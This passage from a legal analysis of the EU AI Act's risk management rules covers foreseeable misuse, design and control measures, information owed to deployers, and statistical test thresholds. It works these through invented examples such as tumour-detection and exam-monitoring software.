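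Providers can fairly reply that some group will always do worse than the average. Suppose a provider divides its applicants into 100 groups of 20, and every applicant has the same 1 per cent risk of wrongful refusal. About 18 of the groups will still contain at least one wrongful refusal by chance, which gives them a rate of 5 per cent or more. A rule that no group may do worse than the average would keep every product off the market.

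Providers can avoid this problem by choosing the groups before they see the results, based on a reason to expect greater exposure. The draft standard's definition helps because it starts from the circumstances that expose people. Small groups can also look safer than they are. If a provider tests the software on 30 applicants without an address and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10 per cent, so the provider needs more cases or outside knowledge. The draft standard calls representatives of affected people, such as charities and ombudspersons, "proxies", and describes consultation as useful for setting acceptance criteria. A homeless charity could probably have predicted the problem with addresses.

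The provider might then change the software to send these cases to a specialist without making a recommendation. Or it might exclude people without an address from the intended purpose. If a caseworker enters such an application anyway, that is foreseeable misuse, and the risk counts again unless the software rejects the application.

### A chatbot used against its terms

A recruiter might paste 200 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the ten best candidates, even though the chatbot's terms of service forbid its use in hiring. This misuse is easy to predict, but Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to identify risks only if the chatbot's intended purpose makes it high-risk.

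Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to keep an AI system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents its system as useful for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertising or examples promote the forbidden use. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the effect as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that avoiding it may be hard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative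 interpretation.

The draft guidelines also define misuse as use outside the intended purpose. Hiring with a chatbot can therefore be either misuse or intended use, depending on how the provider sells it. Treating hiring as intended use makes sense if the provider advertises the chatbot to personnel departments. The case is weaker if the provider has never mentioned hiring, because it then rests on inferring an intention from the provider's silence.

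If the provider has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the recruiter's firm becomes the provider when it uses the chatbot for that high-risk purpose, and must carry out the whole Article 9 procedure itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must normally help with documentation, known failures and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The firm would then have to judge the chatbot's remaining risk without any right to that help under Article 25, and may not even know that it has become a provider.

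Less blatant uses are harder to classify. In one CERRE example, personnel staff rank candidates themselves but use a chatbot to summarise CVs and compare applicants. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes their employer a provider. DLA Piper reports that the test in the draft guidelines is whether a system materially influences the decision. By that test, a comparison that staff rely on probably counts as high-risk use, while putting CV data into a common format does not. CERRE, whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

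### Whether foreseeability has a limit

With a flexible system, almost any use can seem foreseeable. In a 2023 post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, critics of an earlier draft of the Act objected that managing the risks of every possible use of a large model "borders on the impossible", because the provider would have to list all the applications and consider the risks of each to every fundamental right. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also cites the unusually broad range of uses as one reason the risks of general-purpose AI are hard to manage.

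The final Act partly resolves this objection. The draft that the post criticised would have made virtually all such models high-risk because of their flexibility, while the final text classifies systems by their purpose. The draft guidelines bring back some of the problem for chatbots sold for every task, but providers can avoid it by clearly excluding high-risk uses. Providers that prefer not to exclude them can start from the finite list of uses in Annex III.

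Providers can look for the few patterns of behaviour that recur across many uses, such as trusting the output too much, applying the system to people it was not designed for, or trying to trick it, so they do not have to imagine every individual use. They can reasonably search harder where the possible harm is graver, and keep dated records of what they looked for, because almost any accident looks predictable afterwards. Monitoring also helps, but once a provider has seen a misuse in its data, it can no longer call that misuse unforeseeable.

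These replies work less well for AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own. CERRE points out that an agent connected to a company's files might start doing high-risk work, such as assessing employees, although nobody has assigned it that purpose. Article 25 depends on someone having changed the purpose, and here it may be that nobody did. The definition of misuse includes interaction with other systems, so a provider of a high-risk agent cannot ignore such behaviour altogether. But the provider may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a particular company, and according to *Regulating AI Agents*, deployers do not have to anticipate new malicious uses, for example by someone who hijacks an agent. Some of these risks may therefore go unidentified until they cause harm.

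## The order of control measures and the duty to inform deployers

Once a provider has identified the relevant risks, it must reduce them through the three kinds of measure listed in Article 9(5). The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

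Another example, also with invented figures, is software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans. Hospitals use it with newer scanners and with an older type that produces blurrier images. In one year it analyses 10,000 scans that show a tumour, 9,000 from newer scanners and 1,000 from older ones. It misses 180 tumours on scans from the newer scanners (2 per cent) and 120 on scans from the older ones (12 per cent). A radiologist also reads every scan and may notice a tumour the software missed.

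### How strict the order is

Schuett (2022) points out in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the three measures resemble the "three-step method" of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which consists of safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. If a language model produces toxic text, for example, its provider could retrain it, then filter its output, then inform and train the people who use it. The ranking makes sense because each step depends more on people than the one before. A safer design protects everyone, but people can remove a guard, and a warning works only if they read it and act on it.

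EU machinery law requires manufacturers to apply these steps in the order given, and the Medical Devices Regulation lists its own in order of priority. Article 9(5) has no such wording and requires the provider to ensure all three when identifying "the most appropriate" measures.

The wording still puts design ahead of control, because control measures are for risks "that cannot be eliminated". The duty to improve the design also lacks the qualifier "where appropriate", which the duty to add control measures has. Providers must give deployers information about every high-risk system, however safe its design, but under Article 9(5) a warning does not excuse a provider from making a feasible improvement. If the maker of the scan software can reduce the 12 per cent by retraining the software, it cannot just mention the problem in the manual.

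The balance that Article 9(4) allows may affect how much a provider should spend on each step, but it hardly entitles the provider to start with the manual, even if a cheap control sometimes protects people better than an expensive redesign. The scan software is a medical device, so its maker has to follow the order in the Medical Devices Regulation in any case. The weaker wording of the AI Act matters more for software that sorts CVs or assesses benefit claims, where no older product law sets an order.

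With software, it can also be hard to tell design measures from control measures. Schuett treats retraining as design and output filters as control, but a filter is part of the product too. The label matters because the provider must pursue design measures as far as technically feasible, while control measures need only be "adequate". A provider that wanted to avoid an expensive filter could call it a control measure, but would still have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable without it.

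### Whether cost counts

The maker of the scan software can retrain it on the older scans it already has, which would cut the misses on older scanners from 120 to 70. It could also buy many more such scans for €5 million, which would cut the misses to 50. The retraining is clearly compulsory, but it is harder to judge whether the purchase is.

A literal reading of "technically feasible" would require the purchase whatever it cost, as with the second speech model for the emergency-call software. The drafters did not write "reasonably feasible", although they used "reasonably" in Article 9(3).

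A provider could also raise cost under the limit in Article 9(3). If the only available measure cost more than the product could ever earn, the provider could argue that it cannot reasonably reduce the risk and that Article 9 therefore does not cover it. Cost would then decide whether the provider has to deal with a risk at all, but not how far it has to reduce it. The argument also fails for the scan software. Cheap retraining reduces the risk, so Article 9 covers that risk, and on a literal reading the provider must then buy the extra scans as well.

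Fraser and Bello y Villarino give a practical reason against such a strict reading. Customers usually end up paying for safety measures, so an expensive one can make a useful system unaffordable. They quote ISO guidance for medical device makers that recognises this problem but warns against using economic practicability to justify unnecessary risk. Under this guidance, a provider would have to show that the €5 million would make the system unaffordable for hospitals, not just reduce its own profit.

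This is a sensible policy, but the Commission rejected economic considerations for medical devices, and "technically feasible" does not clearly allow them for AI. A provider that refuses the purchase because of its cost takes a legal risk.

### Whether a provider must give up accuracy

The maker could also remove the difference between scanners by making the software ignore the fine image texture that older machines blur. The software would then miss 6 per cent of tumours on both types of scanner.

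| Design | Missed on newer scanners | Missed on older scanners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Retrained on existing scans | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Fine texture ignored | 540 | 60 | 600 |

For the hazard of older scanners alone, ignoring the texture is a feasible design change that halves the risk. But it doubles the number of missed tumours overall, and the overall risk also has to be acceptable, so the provider can refuse the change. The provider still has to justify the higher miss rate on older scanners, which the retraining reduces without making anyone else worse off.

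The answer may differ when the loss of accuracy mainly hurts the customer. Suppose a hiring tool uses gaps in applicants' careers to predict who will stay in the job. Using the gaps makes its predictions slightly more accurate but lowers the ranking of many women. Without this data, the tool is less useful to the employer, but that is not a risk that Article 9 covers. Removing this data is technically feasible, and the provider would struggle to find an exception in Article 9(5) that lets it keep using the gaps. The provider could still point out that a less accurate ranking is also unfair to some applicants, and it would have to weigh that harm.

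Fraser and Bello y Villarino would count lost usefulness more generally, including the loss of a system's ability to reduce errors in administrative, medical or financial decisions. As with benefits in general, their argument is more persuasive where the errors harm the people the system assesses than where they only cost the customer money.

A provider must record its decisions in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, these include decisions about trade-offs between the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements. The documentation must also explain the key design choices and the assumptions behind them.

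### Control measures and the inattentive radiologist

After retraining, the software still misses 70 of the 1,000 tumours on older scanners. Suppose radiologists who read a scan attentively notice 60 per cent of the tumours the software misses, while those who trust the software notice only 20 per cent. If all the radiologists trust it, 56 of the 70 tumours remain undetected.

The provider could make the software recognise scans from older machines and withhold its result until the radiologist has entered their own findings. If this made every radiologist attentive, 28 tumours would remain undetected. If the provider instead put a warning in the manual and half the radiologists acted on it, 42 would remain undetected.

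These results depend on the assumptions about behaviour, for which the Act gives no figures. A provider cannot tell from the wording of a warning how many people will follow it, but it could find out through the tests that Article 9(6) requires to identify the most appropriate measures. For example, two groups of radiologists could read the same scans, including some that the software gets wrong. One group would see a warning, the other would have to enter its findings before seeing the software's output, and the provider would count the tumours each group missed.

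Even this test could overstate how well the warning works. Radiologists may read more carefully than usual when they know they are being watched, and people tend to stop noticing a message they see every day. The provider should repeat the test after some months of ordinary use. It should also check that radiologists don't respond to the withheld result by entering a quick guess to get past the screen.

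Human oversight has another weakness as a control measure. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, but according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they remain free to organise their own resources for carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The maker of the scan software may assume that two radiologists will read every scan from an older machine, but it cannot ensure that the hospital has two on duty. A provider should therefore be cautious about relying on a control measure that needs extra staff.

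### What replaced the duty to communicate residual risks

After its rule on acceptable risk, the 2021 proposal stated, "Those residual risks shall be communicated to the user." The Act now calls the user the deployer. Schuett reports that the French presidency of the Council suggested deleting the sentence and that the Czech presidency followed. The final Article 9(5) omits it and refers only to the information required under Article 13.

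The deletion may have been tidying, since the proposal already had an Article 13 on information for users, although the two duties differ. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must describe "any known or foreseeable circumstance" of intended use or foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Recital 65 says this is so that the deployer is aware of these circumstances and takes them into account.

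The provider thus has to describe the circumstances that create a risk, but Article 13 does not expressly require it to state how much risk remains. For example, the maker of the scan software must warn hospitals that images from older scanners can lead to missed tumours, but its estimate that 28 or 42 patients in 1,000 will go undiagnosed is not on the Article 13 list. The duty is still fairly broad, because it covers every known circumstance that may lead to a risk, even if the provider believes that its measures have dealt with the risk.

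| Information | Does the provider owe it to the deployer? | Example for the scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Yes | Marking suspected tumours for a radiologist to check |
| Expected accuracy and what may affect it | Yes | Finds 97.5 per cent of tumours, less reliable on older scanners |
| Circumstances that may lead to risks | Yes | Blurry images, radiologists who rely on the software alone |
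| Human oversight measures | Yes | Radiologists enter their own findings before seeing the result |
| Performance for particular groups of people | When appropriate | Lower accuracy for patients with scarred lungs |
| Size of the remaining risk | Not on the list | Estimated number of undetected tumours |
| Test reports and trade-offs | Not on the list | Why the provider did not buy more scans |
| Acceptance criteria | Not on the list | The miss rate at which the provider would not have sold the software |

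The provider must state the expected accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it, but the list of required information mentions separate performance figures only for groups of people, not for older scanners. A manual could give an overall figure of 97.5 per cent and add that results "may be less reliable" on some scanners, without disclosing that the software finds only 93 per cent of tumours on the older ones.

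That manual would probably still breach Article 13. The instructions must be complete and clear, and Article 13(1) requires enough transparency for deployers to meet their own obligations under the Act. A hospital has to monitor how the software performs, and it can hardly do so without knowing what performance to expect.

*Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the information should help deployers choose the right system, and that the instructions should include examples of limitations and excluded uses where appropriate. Article 13 only requires the instructions to accompany the system, so a hospital comparing two products should ask for both sets of instructions before it buys.

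### Who sees the acceptance criteria

The provider's reasoning belongs in the technical documentation, which must contain a detailed description of the risk management system, the foreseeable sources of risk, the accuracy for specific groups, and signed test reports. Any written acceptance criteria would belong there too. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare this file for national authorities and notified bodies, and does not mention deployers.

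A deployer therefore has no right under Article 13 to see the provider's acceptance criteria. The list in that article is only a minimum, so a large hospital group can ask for the criteria in its contract, but a small clinic probably lacks the bargaining power.

Providers have some good reasons for keeping their risk acceptance criteria to themselves. The file may contain business secrets, and a radiologist has more use for a list of unsuitable scanners than for an explanation of tolerable risk. But the criteria would help a hospital decide how far to trust the provider. If the hospital learned that the provider would have sold the software even with a miss rate of 15 per cent, it might want to run its own tests before using it.

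### The deployer has to judge the risk as well

Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, ensure that the people who oversee it have the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how it works. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital that decides which scanners to connect to the software controls its input data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, these duties start in December 2027 for Annex III systems and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as the scan software.

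A deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when its staff follow the instructions. In this rule, "risk" has a narrower meaning than in Article 9. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, reproduces the definition from general EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it may cause harm to a degree beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose or foreseeable use.

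The deployer thus has to judge for itself what is acceptable, usually without knowing how the provider made its own judgement. Suppose a hospital finds that the software has missed 9 of the last 60 tumours (15 per cent) on its older scanner. If the manual gives an expected miss rate of 7 per cent, the hospital can work out that a result this bad would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so it has good reason to suspect that something is wrong. If the manual only mentions lower reliability, the hospital cannot tell whether it has found a fault or a weakness that the provider knew about and accepted.

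Deployers must also keep any system logs under their control for at least six months, which helps with such checks. But a missed tumour may come to light only when the patient falls ill a year later, and a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have a record of what the software did.

### Impact assessments under Article 27

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A welfare office that uses software to assess benefit claims must do the assessment, but a supermarket that uses software to sort CVs need not. A hospital that uses the scan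 software is also exempt, because that software is high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III.

The welfare office must describe how and how often it will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what specific harm they may suffer, and how staff will oversee the system. It must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, for example through a complaints procedure. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

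The office has to take the provider's instructions into account in this assessment, so it needs to know if the software wrongly refuses applicants without a fixed address far more often than others. This helps to interpret the words "when appropriate" in Article 13. Since transparency must enable deployers to meet their own duties, providers should have to give performance figures for a group if a deployer needs them to assess the harm to that group.

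The European Commission's *Recital 96* page recommends that deployers consider relevant information beyond the instructions, and suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on an impact assessment the provider has already carried out, which may reveal more of the provider's reasoning than the instructions do.

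Article 27 has no equivalent of the words "judged to be acceptable". The office must identify the harm, plan for it and report it, but the article does not require the office to give up the software if the harm is too great. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still prevent the office from using it.

The people whom the system assesses receive less information. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system, but it does not mention error rates. An applicant without an address would learn that the office uses software, but not that it fails more often for people like them.

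### Whether a warning can make a risk acceptable

Article 9(5) lists providing information among the measures that must make the residual risk acceptable, so its wording allows a provider to count an effective warning towards reducing that risk.

Medical device manufacturers once had to follow a stricter rule in the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, which barred them from counting information for users as reducing risk. The argument was that the law required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks, and telling users about a risk that is already residual cannot make it smaller. The AI Act no longer contains the sentence that could support a similar argument, so the deletion may have made it easier for providers to count warnings as risk reduction.

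Even so, a provider should count only the effect it can demonstrate. For the scan software, that means 42 undetected tumours if tests show that half the radiologists heed the warning, and 56 if the provider has no evidence that any do. A provider that assumes every reader will obey could make almost any product look acceptable by adding warnings to its manual.

Warnings also differ in how easy they are to follow. Trained staff can follow a clear instruction such as "Do not use on patients under 18", and the software can enforce it by checking the date of birth. "Check results carefully" requires constant attention from people who may have bought the software to save time. Giving no credit to clear instructions would be too strict, since many useful medical products are safe only if professionals follow the instructions.

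A hospital's agreement to use the software after reading the warning is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable, because patients bear most of the risk and never see the manual. The warning reduces the risk only if the hospital changes what it does, for example by sending these patients to a newer scanner.

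## Metrics and probabilistic thresholds in testing

A provider that relies on a safety measure must show that the measure works, and Article 9(6) to (8) set out how the provider must test. Software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that detect prohibited behaviour during tests. In this example, students sit a million exams a year under such software. All figures in the example are invented.

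### What the tests are for

Tests under Article 9(6) must identify the most appropriate safety measures and ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Schuett doubts that systems can be tested against every requirement, since there seems to be no metric for good documentation.

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. The natural reading is a limit on how often something may happen, for example that exam-monitoring software may flag an honest student for cheating in at most 1 in 10,000 exams.

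The Act does not prescribe a measure of consistency either, and a system's error rate can stay the same while its individual results change. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Eight plausible set-ups each agreed with human coders on 68.2 to 70.3 per cent of the questions, but disagreed with one another on 24.3 per cent. When Yorke ran one set-up five times unchanged, 5.4 per cent of the questions changed label at least once. This was one task with an old model, and newer models may be steadier. But two versions of the exam software could have the same error rate and accuse different students.

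### Metric, threshold and judgement

A metric is a measure of performance, such as the share of honest exams that the software flags. A threshold is the value the provider requires, here at most 1 in 10,000. With the same metric and threshold, whether the resulting harm is acceptable depends on what happens to the students. If a lecturer checks every flagged recording before anyone contacts the student, 100 false flags a year may take only some hours of work. If universities cancel the exam automatically, 100 students lose a result they earned.

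Choosing a metric involves a view about which errors matter. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. If one exam in 500 involves cheating, software that never flags anyone is also right 99.8 per cent of the time. It never accuses an honest student, so it would pass the 1 in 10,000 threshold. The provider therefore needs a second metric, the share of cheats the software catches, and has to decide how many missed cheats are as bad as one false accusation.

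Annex IV requires the technical documentation to explain why the metrics suit the system. It does not expressly require the same for thresholds, although the provider must describe its risk management in detail. Official guidance also concentrates on metrics. A non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) uses software for detecting false police reports as an example. It evaluates the software with a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification, but sets no minimum score for putting the software on the market. The guide identifies the risk that the police treat a genuine complaint as false, but the score does not measure how often that would happen.

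A provider can set a threshold based on how much harm it considers acceptable. If it accepts at most 20 false accusations a year across a million exams, the threshold is 1 in 50,000. It can also base the threshold on how well people do the job now, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with an average person or the best one. They would require better performance from software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups than from software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

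### Why the threshold comes first

Suppose the provider hoped for a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000, but its test produces 9 false flags in 30,000 honest exams, or about 1 in 3,300. If the provider could set the threshold after seeing this result, it could choose 1 in 3,000 and pass. Any product could pass this way, so a pass would not show that its error rate is acceptable.

Providers can also improve a metric by choosing the test cases after seeing the results. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the accuracy of the standard set-up rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no label changed. The exam software's measured performance would improve in the same way if its provider dropped the badly lit recordings after seeing that they caused most of the false flags. A metric is therefore properly "prior defined" only if the provider has also decided in advance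 which cases count.

Article 9(8) allows providers to test throughout development, so they do not need to know what a new product will achieve before they try it. They can set provisional thresholds for early versions, revise them, and then test the final version against a fixed threshold on new recordings. AESIA similarly warns developers not to adjust a system using its test data, because the results will then look too good. A dated test plan can prove that the provider fixed the threshold before the final test. The draft risk management standard, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, defines the test plan as a written document in the provider's risk management file.

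### What a clean test proves

A test without any failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the software flags honest students at a rate p, the chance of seeing no false flag in n exams is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n exams without a false flag, the provider can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 exams without a false flag.

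A single failure raises the number considerably.

| False flags in the test | Honest exams needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 47,400 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | About 77,500 |

The provider has to choose the row in advance. If it plans for 30,000 exams but lets itself add 17,400 more after one false flag, so as to qualify under the second row, software with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 passes almost 8 per cent of the time instead of 5.

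A test that allows no failures will also sometimes reject good software. Software that flags only 1 honest student in 100,000 would produce at least one false flag in 30,000 exams, and so fail the test, about a quarter of the time. If the test instead used 47,400 exams and allowed one false flag, the same software would fail only about 8 per cent of the time.

A system that passes its test may still harm many people. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million exams a year produce about 100 false flags. For graver harms, a provider might want a rate below 1 in a million, and showing this would take about three million trials without a failure. Most providers cannot run that many, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as a design that makes the failure impossible or limits the damage.

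A provider might instead assign zero probability to a harm it has never observed. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn that this rewards providers for collecting little data, and class it as a form of "risk hacking", or choosing the method that makes a risk look small. Using the upper bound removes the reward because less data gives a higher bound. For example, 300 trials without the harm support only a rate below 1 in 100.

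### Per exam, per student or per year

Gasiola and colleagues also point out that a probability depends on the event it refers to. A harm can be very unlikely in a single interaction but almost certain to happen somewhere within a year. For example, software that flags 1 honest exam in 10,000 is unlikely to flag any particular honest exam, but it will almost certainly flag at least one if it checks enough of them.

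| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The software flags an honest student in a particular exam | 0.01 per cent |
| A student gets at least one false flag in a degree with 30 exams | 0.3 per cent |
| A university with 20,000 exams a year has at least one false flag | 86 per cent |
| At least one of the million exams in a year leads to a false flag | Practically 100 per cent |

A provider could cite the first row to call the risk negligible, and a students' union could cite the last to call it a certainty. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating risk under several interpretations. The risk over a whole degree is probably the most useful figure for the student, while an authority that wants to know how much harm the product does needs the yearly total.

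The yearly number of false flags depends on sales. If the provider triples its sales, the same threshold allows 300 false flags a year instead of 100. A limit on the yearly total would hold a successful firm to a stricter accuracy standard than a small rival with an identical product. That seems unfair if only the risk to the individual student matters, since it is the same with either product. But a flaw in the more popular product harms more people, and its maker can usually afford larger tests.

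The second and third rows assume that false flags occur at random. In practice, a student with a facial tic may be flagged in exam after exam. If so, fewer students would be affected than the table suggests, but some would have to defend themselves repeatedly.

### What a test can miss

As with the benefit applicants who have no address, finding no errors in a small group proves little. If 150 of the 30,000 test exams involve students with involuntary movements and the software flags none of them, its true rate for this group could still be 2 per cent, or 200 times the threshold. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 for the group, the provider would need 30,000 exams by such students, which it is unlikely to find. It could set a looser threshold for the group and justify it, or advise universities to have a person supervise these students instead. Combinations of characteristics are even harder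 to test. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, a test set can have the right proportions of women and of black people and still misrepresent black women.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) criticised the draft Act for never mentioning randomness, and the final Article 9 does not mention it either. If the provider films paid volunteers at tidy desks, even 30,000 clean exams show little about how the system performs for students in shared kitchens. If only 300 volunteers sat those exams, the exams also give far less evidence than 30,000 from different students would, because recordings of the same person resemble each other.

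The amount of cheating can also differ between testing and real use. Suppose the software catches 80 per cent of cheats and flags 1 honest exam in 10,000. If one exam in 500 involves cheating, about 94 per cent of its flags are correct. At a university where only one exam in 10,000 involves cheating, more than half of the flags are wrong, even with the same software. Lecturers there would be mistaken to trust a flag because of the provider's test results.

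Test results also go out of date. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft European standard from March 2026 on evaluating computer vision, describes its metrics as measurements at one point in time that cannot guarantee stable performance on their own. Performance can change as students buy new webcams and invent new ways of cheating, and the software may also rely on another company's model that changes. Yorke ran the repeats five months after the main experiment and had not fixed the exact version of the model, so some of the differences between set-ups may come from changes over time.

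A provider may lack the information to investigate such changes. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers of hiring software. They found that a provider that uses another company's closed model may struggle to get the technical details it needs to prove compliance. Such a provider should at least stay on one model version where it can, and repeat its tests when the version changes.

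Some harms do not appear in any error rate. Exam-monitoring software that makes no mistakes still films students in their bedrooms, and the draft risk management standard counts interference with a fundamental right as harm even when the person suffers no detriment. Honest students may also do worse because they are afraid to look away from the screen. The provider has to consider these harms separately, however good its test results are.

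### Standards and benchmarks

Neither the risk management draft nor the planned accuracy standard is likely to supply the missing thresholds. According to the table of contents on iTeh Standards, the draft's testing clause covers general requirements, the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels. Under its definitions, a test report may include statistical analysis but does not have to.

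The European standardisation body CEN originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one standard, but a separate project on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, began in August 2026. It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, so it is unlikely to limit how many honest students a product may flag. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to regulate procedure and to leave the thresholds to providers and, in the end, to enforcement authorities.

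Official guidance rarely includes figures. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing but leave important choices about metrics and thresholds to providers and public bodies. One British framework gives an illustrative threshold, under which reviewers must find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. That threshold might be adequate for summaries of consultation responses, but it would hardly be adequate for accusations of cheating.

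Public benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, do not fill the gap either. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage their development, but in April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still considered it uncertain whether anyone was developing them for this purpose. They also note that machine learning researchers mostly test which model is better, whereas the Act requires a system to be good enough for a particular use. AESIA recommends reporting results on widely used benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A good result can help justify the choice of a component, but it is weak evidence that the exam software treats students fairly, and the Act does not attach a presumption of conformity to it.

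### Testing on real students

Article 9(7) allows providers to test a system in real-world conditions under Article 60 before they sell it. The market surveillance authority must approve the provider's test plan, and the test may normally last up to six months, with one possible extension of up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so a university could not fail a student because of a flag raised during the test. The 2026 amendment widened the range of systems that can use this procedure.

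Such a test would show how the software performs with poor lighting, old webcams and shared kitchens, and a few large universities could supply 30,000 exams in one term. But the students who agree to take part are not a random sample. Those with a tic or an unreliable connection may be the most likely to refuse, because they expect the software to flag them.

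## The state of the art as a legal yardstick

The Act leaves test thresholds to providers but gives them the state of the art as a benchmark. Under Article 8(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". Risk management under Article 9 is one of these requirements, so the state of the art helps determine how far a provider must reduce risk.

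### What the phrase does in the Act

The Act repeatedly uses the phrase "state of the art" but never defines it. Under Recital 64, providers' measures should be proportionate and effective and take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. Recital 65 adds that risk management measures should be the most appropriate in light of the state of the art in AI. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires evaluations with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", without the words "generally acknowledged".

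Article 8(1) refers to what good technique can achieve at the time, whereas other laws often set a numerical limit, such as the amount of lead allowed in each litre of drinking water, which a laboratory can check. The article thus sets a standard of effort instead of a level of risk, and some risk remains after a provider has done what its field regards as proper. Because the standard changes as techniques improve, Parliament does not have to amend the Act each time.

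The words "taking into account" allow a provider to depart from usual practice for a good reason, for example because a common safeguard does not suit its product, but the provider cannot ignore what others do.

A small budget is a weaker reason for falling short of the state of the art. *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* explains that the state of the art in EU law on IT security does not depend on what an individual firm can afford. That law accounts for cost through other words, such as "proportionate". Article 50(2) of the AI Act, on marking AI-generated content, mentions the costs of implementation. Article 8(1) does not, so a provider of a high-risk system can rely only on the word "proportionate" in the recital.

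### The Kalkar ladder

Courts had to interpret such phrases long before AI. In the 1970s, a farm owner sued to revoke the licence for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, in western Germany. The German Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld the law and compared three yardsticks that legislators can use.

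| Yardstick | What a technique needs | How an authority applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Practical success and the approval of most practitioners | It finds out the majority opinion |
| State of the art | Effectiveness, without general recognition | It must judge disputes between experts |
| State of science and technology | Support from the latest research | It must follow the research itself |

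Each stricter standard protects people better but makes the law harder to apply. Generally accepted rules are easy to establish but lag behind technical progress. The court considered such open terms constitutional because rigid rules would hold back both technology and safety.

Schmitz argues that the same ladder works in EU law. *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion published by the Swiss environment agency (BAFU), similarly sorts EU and Swiss provisions into these three types by how widespread the required technique is.

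A technique usually starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and turns into a generally accepted rule as more firms adopt it. Practitioners may eventually stop recognising it, and firms can then no longer rely on it.

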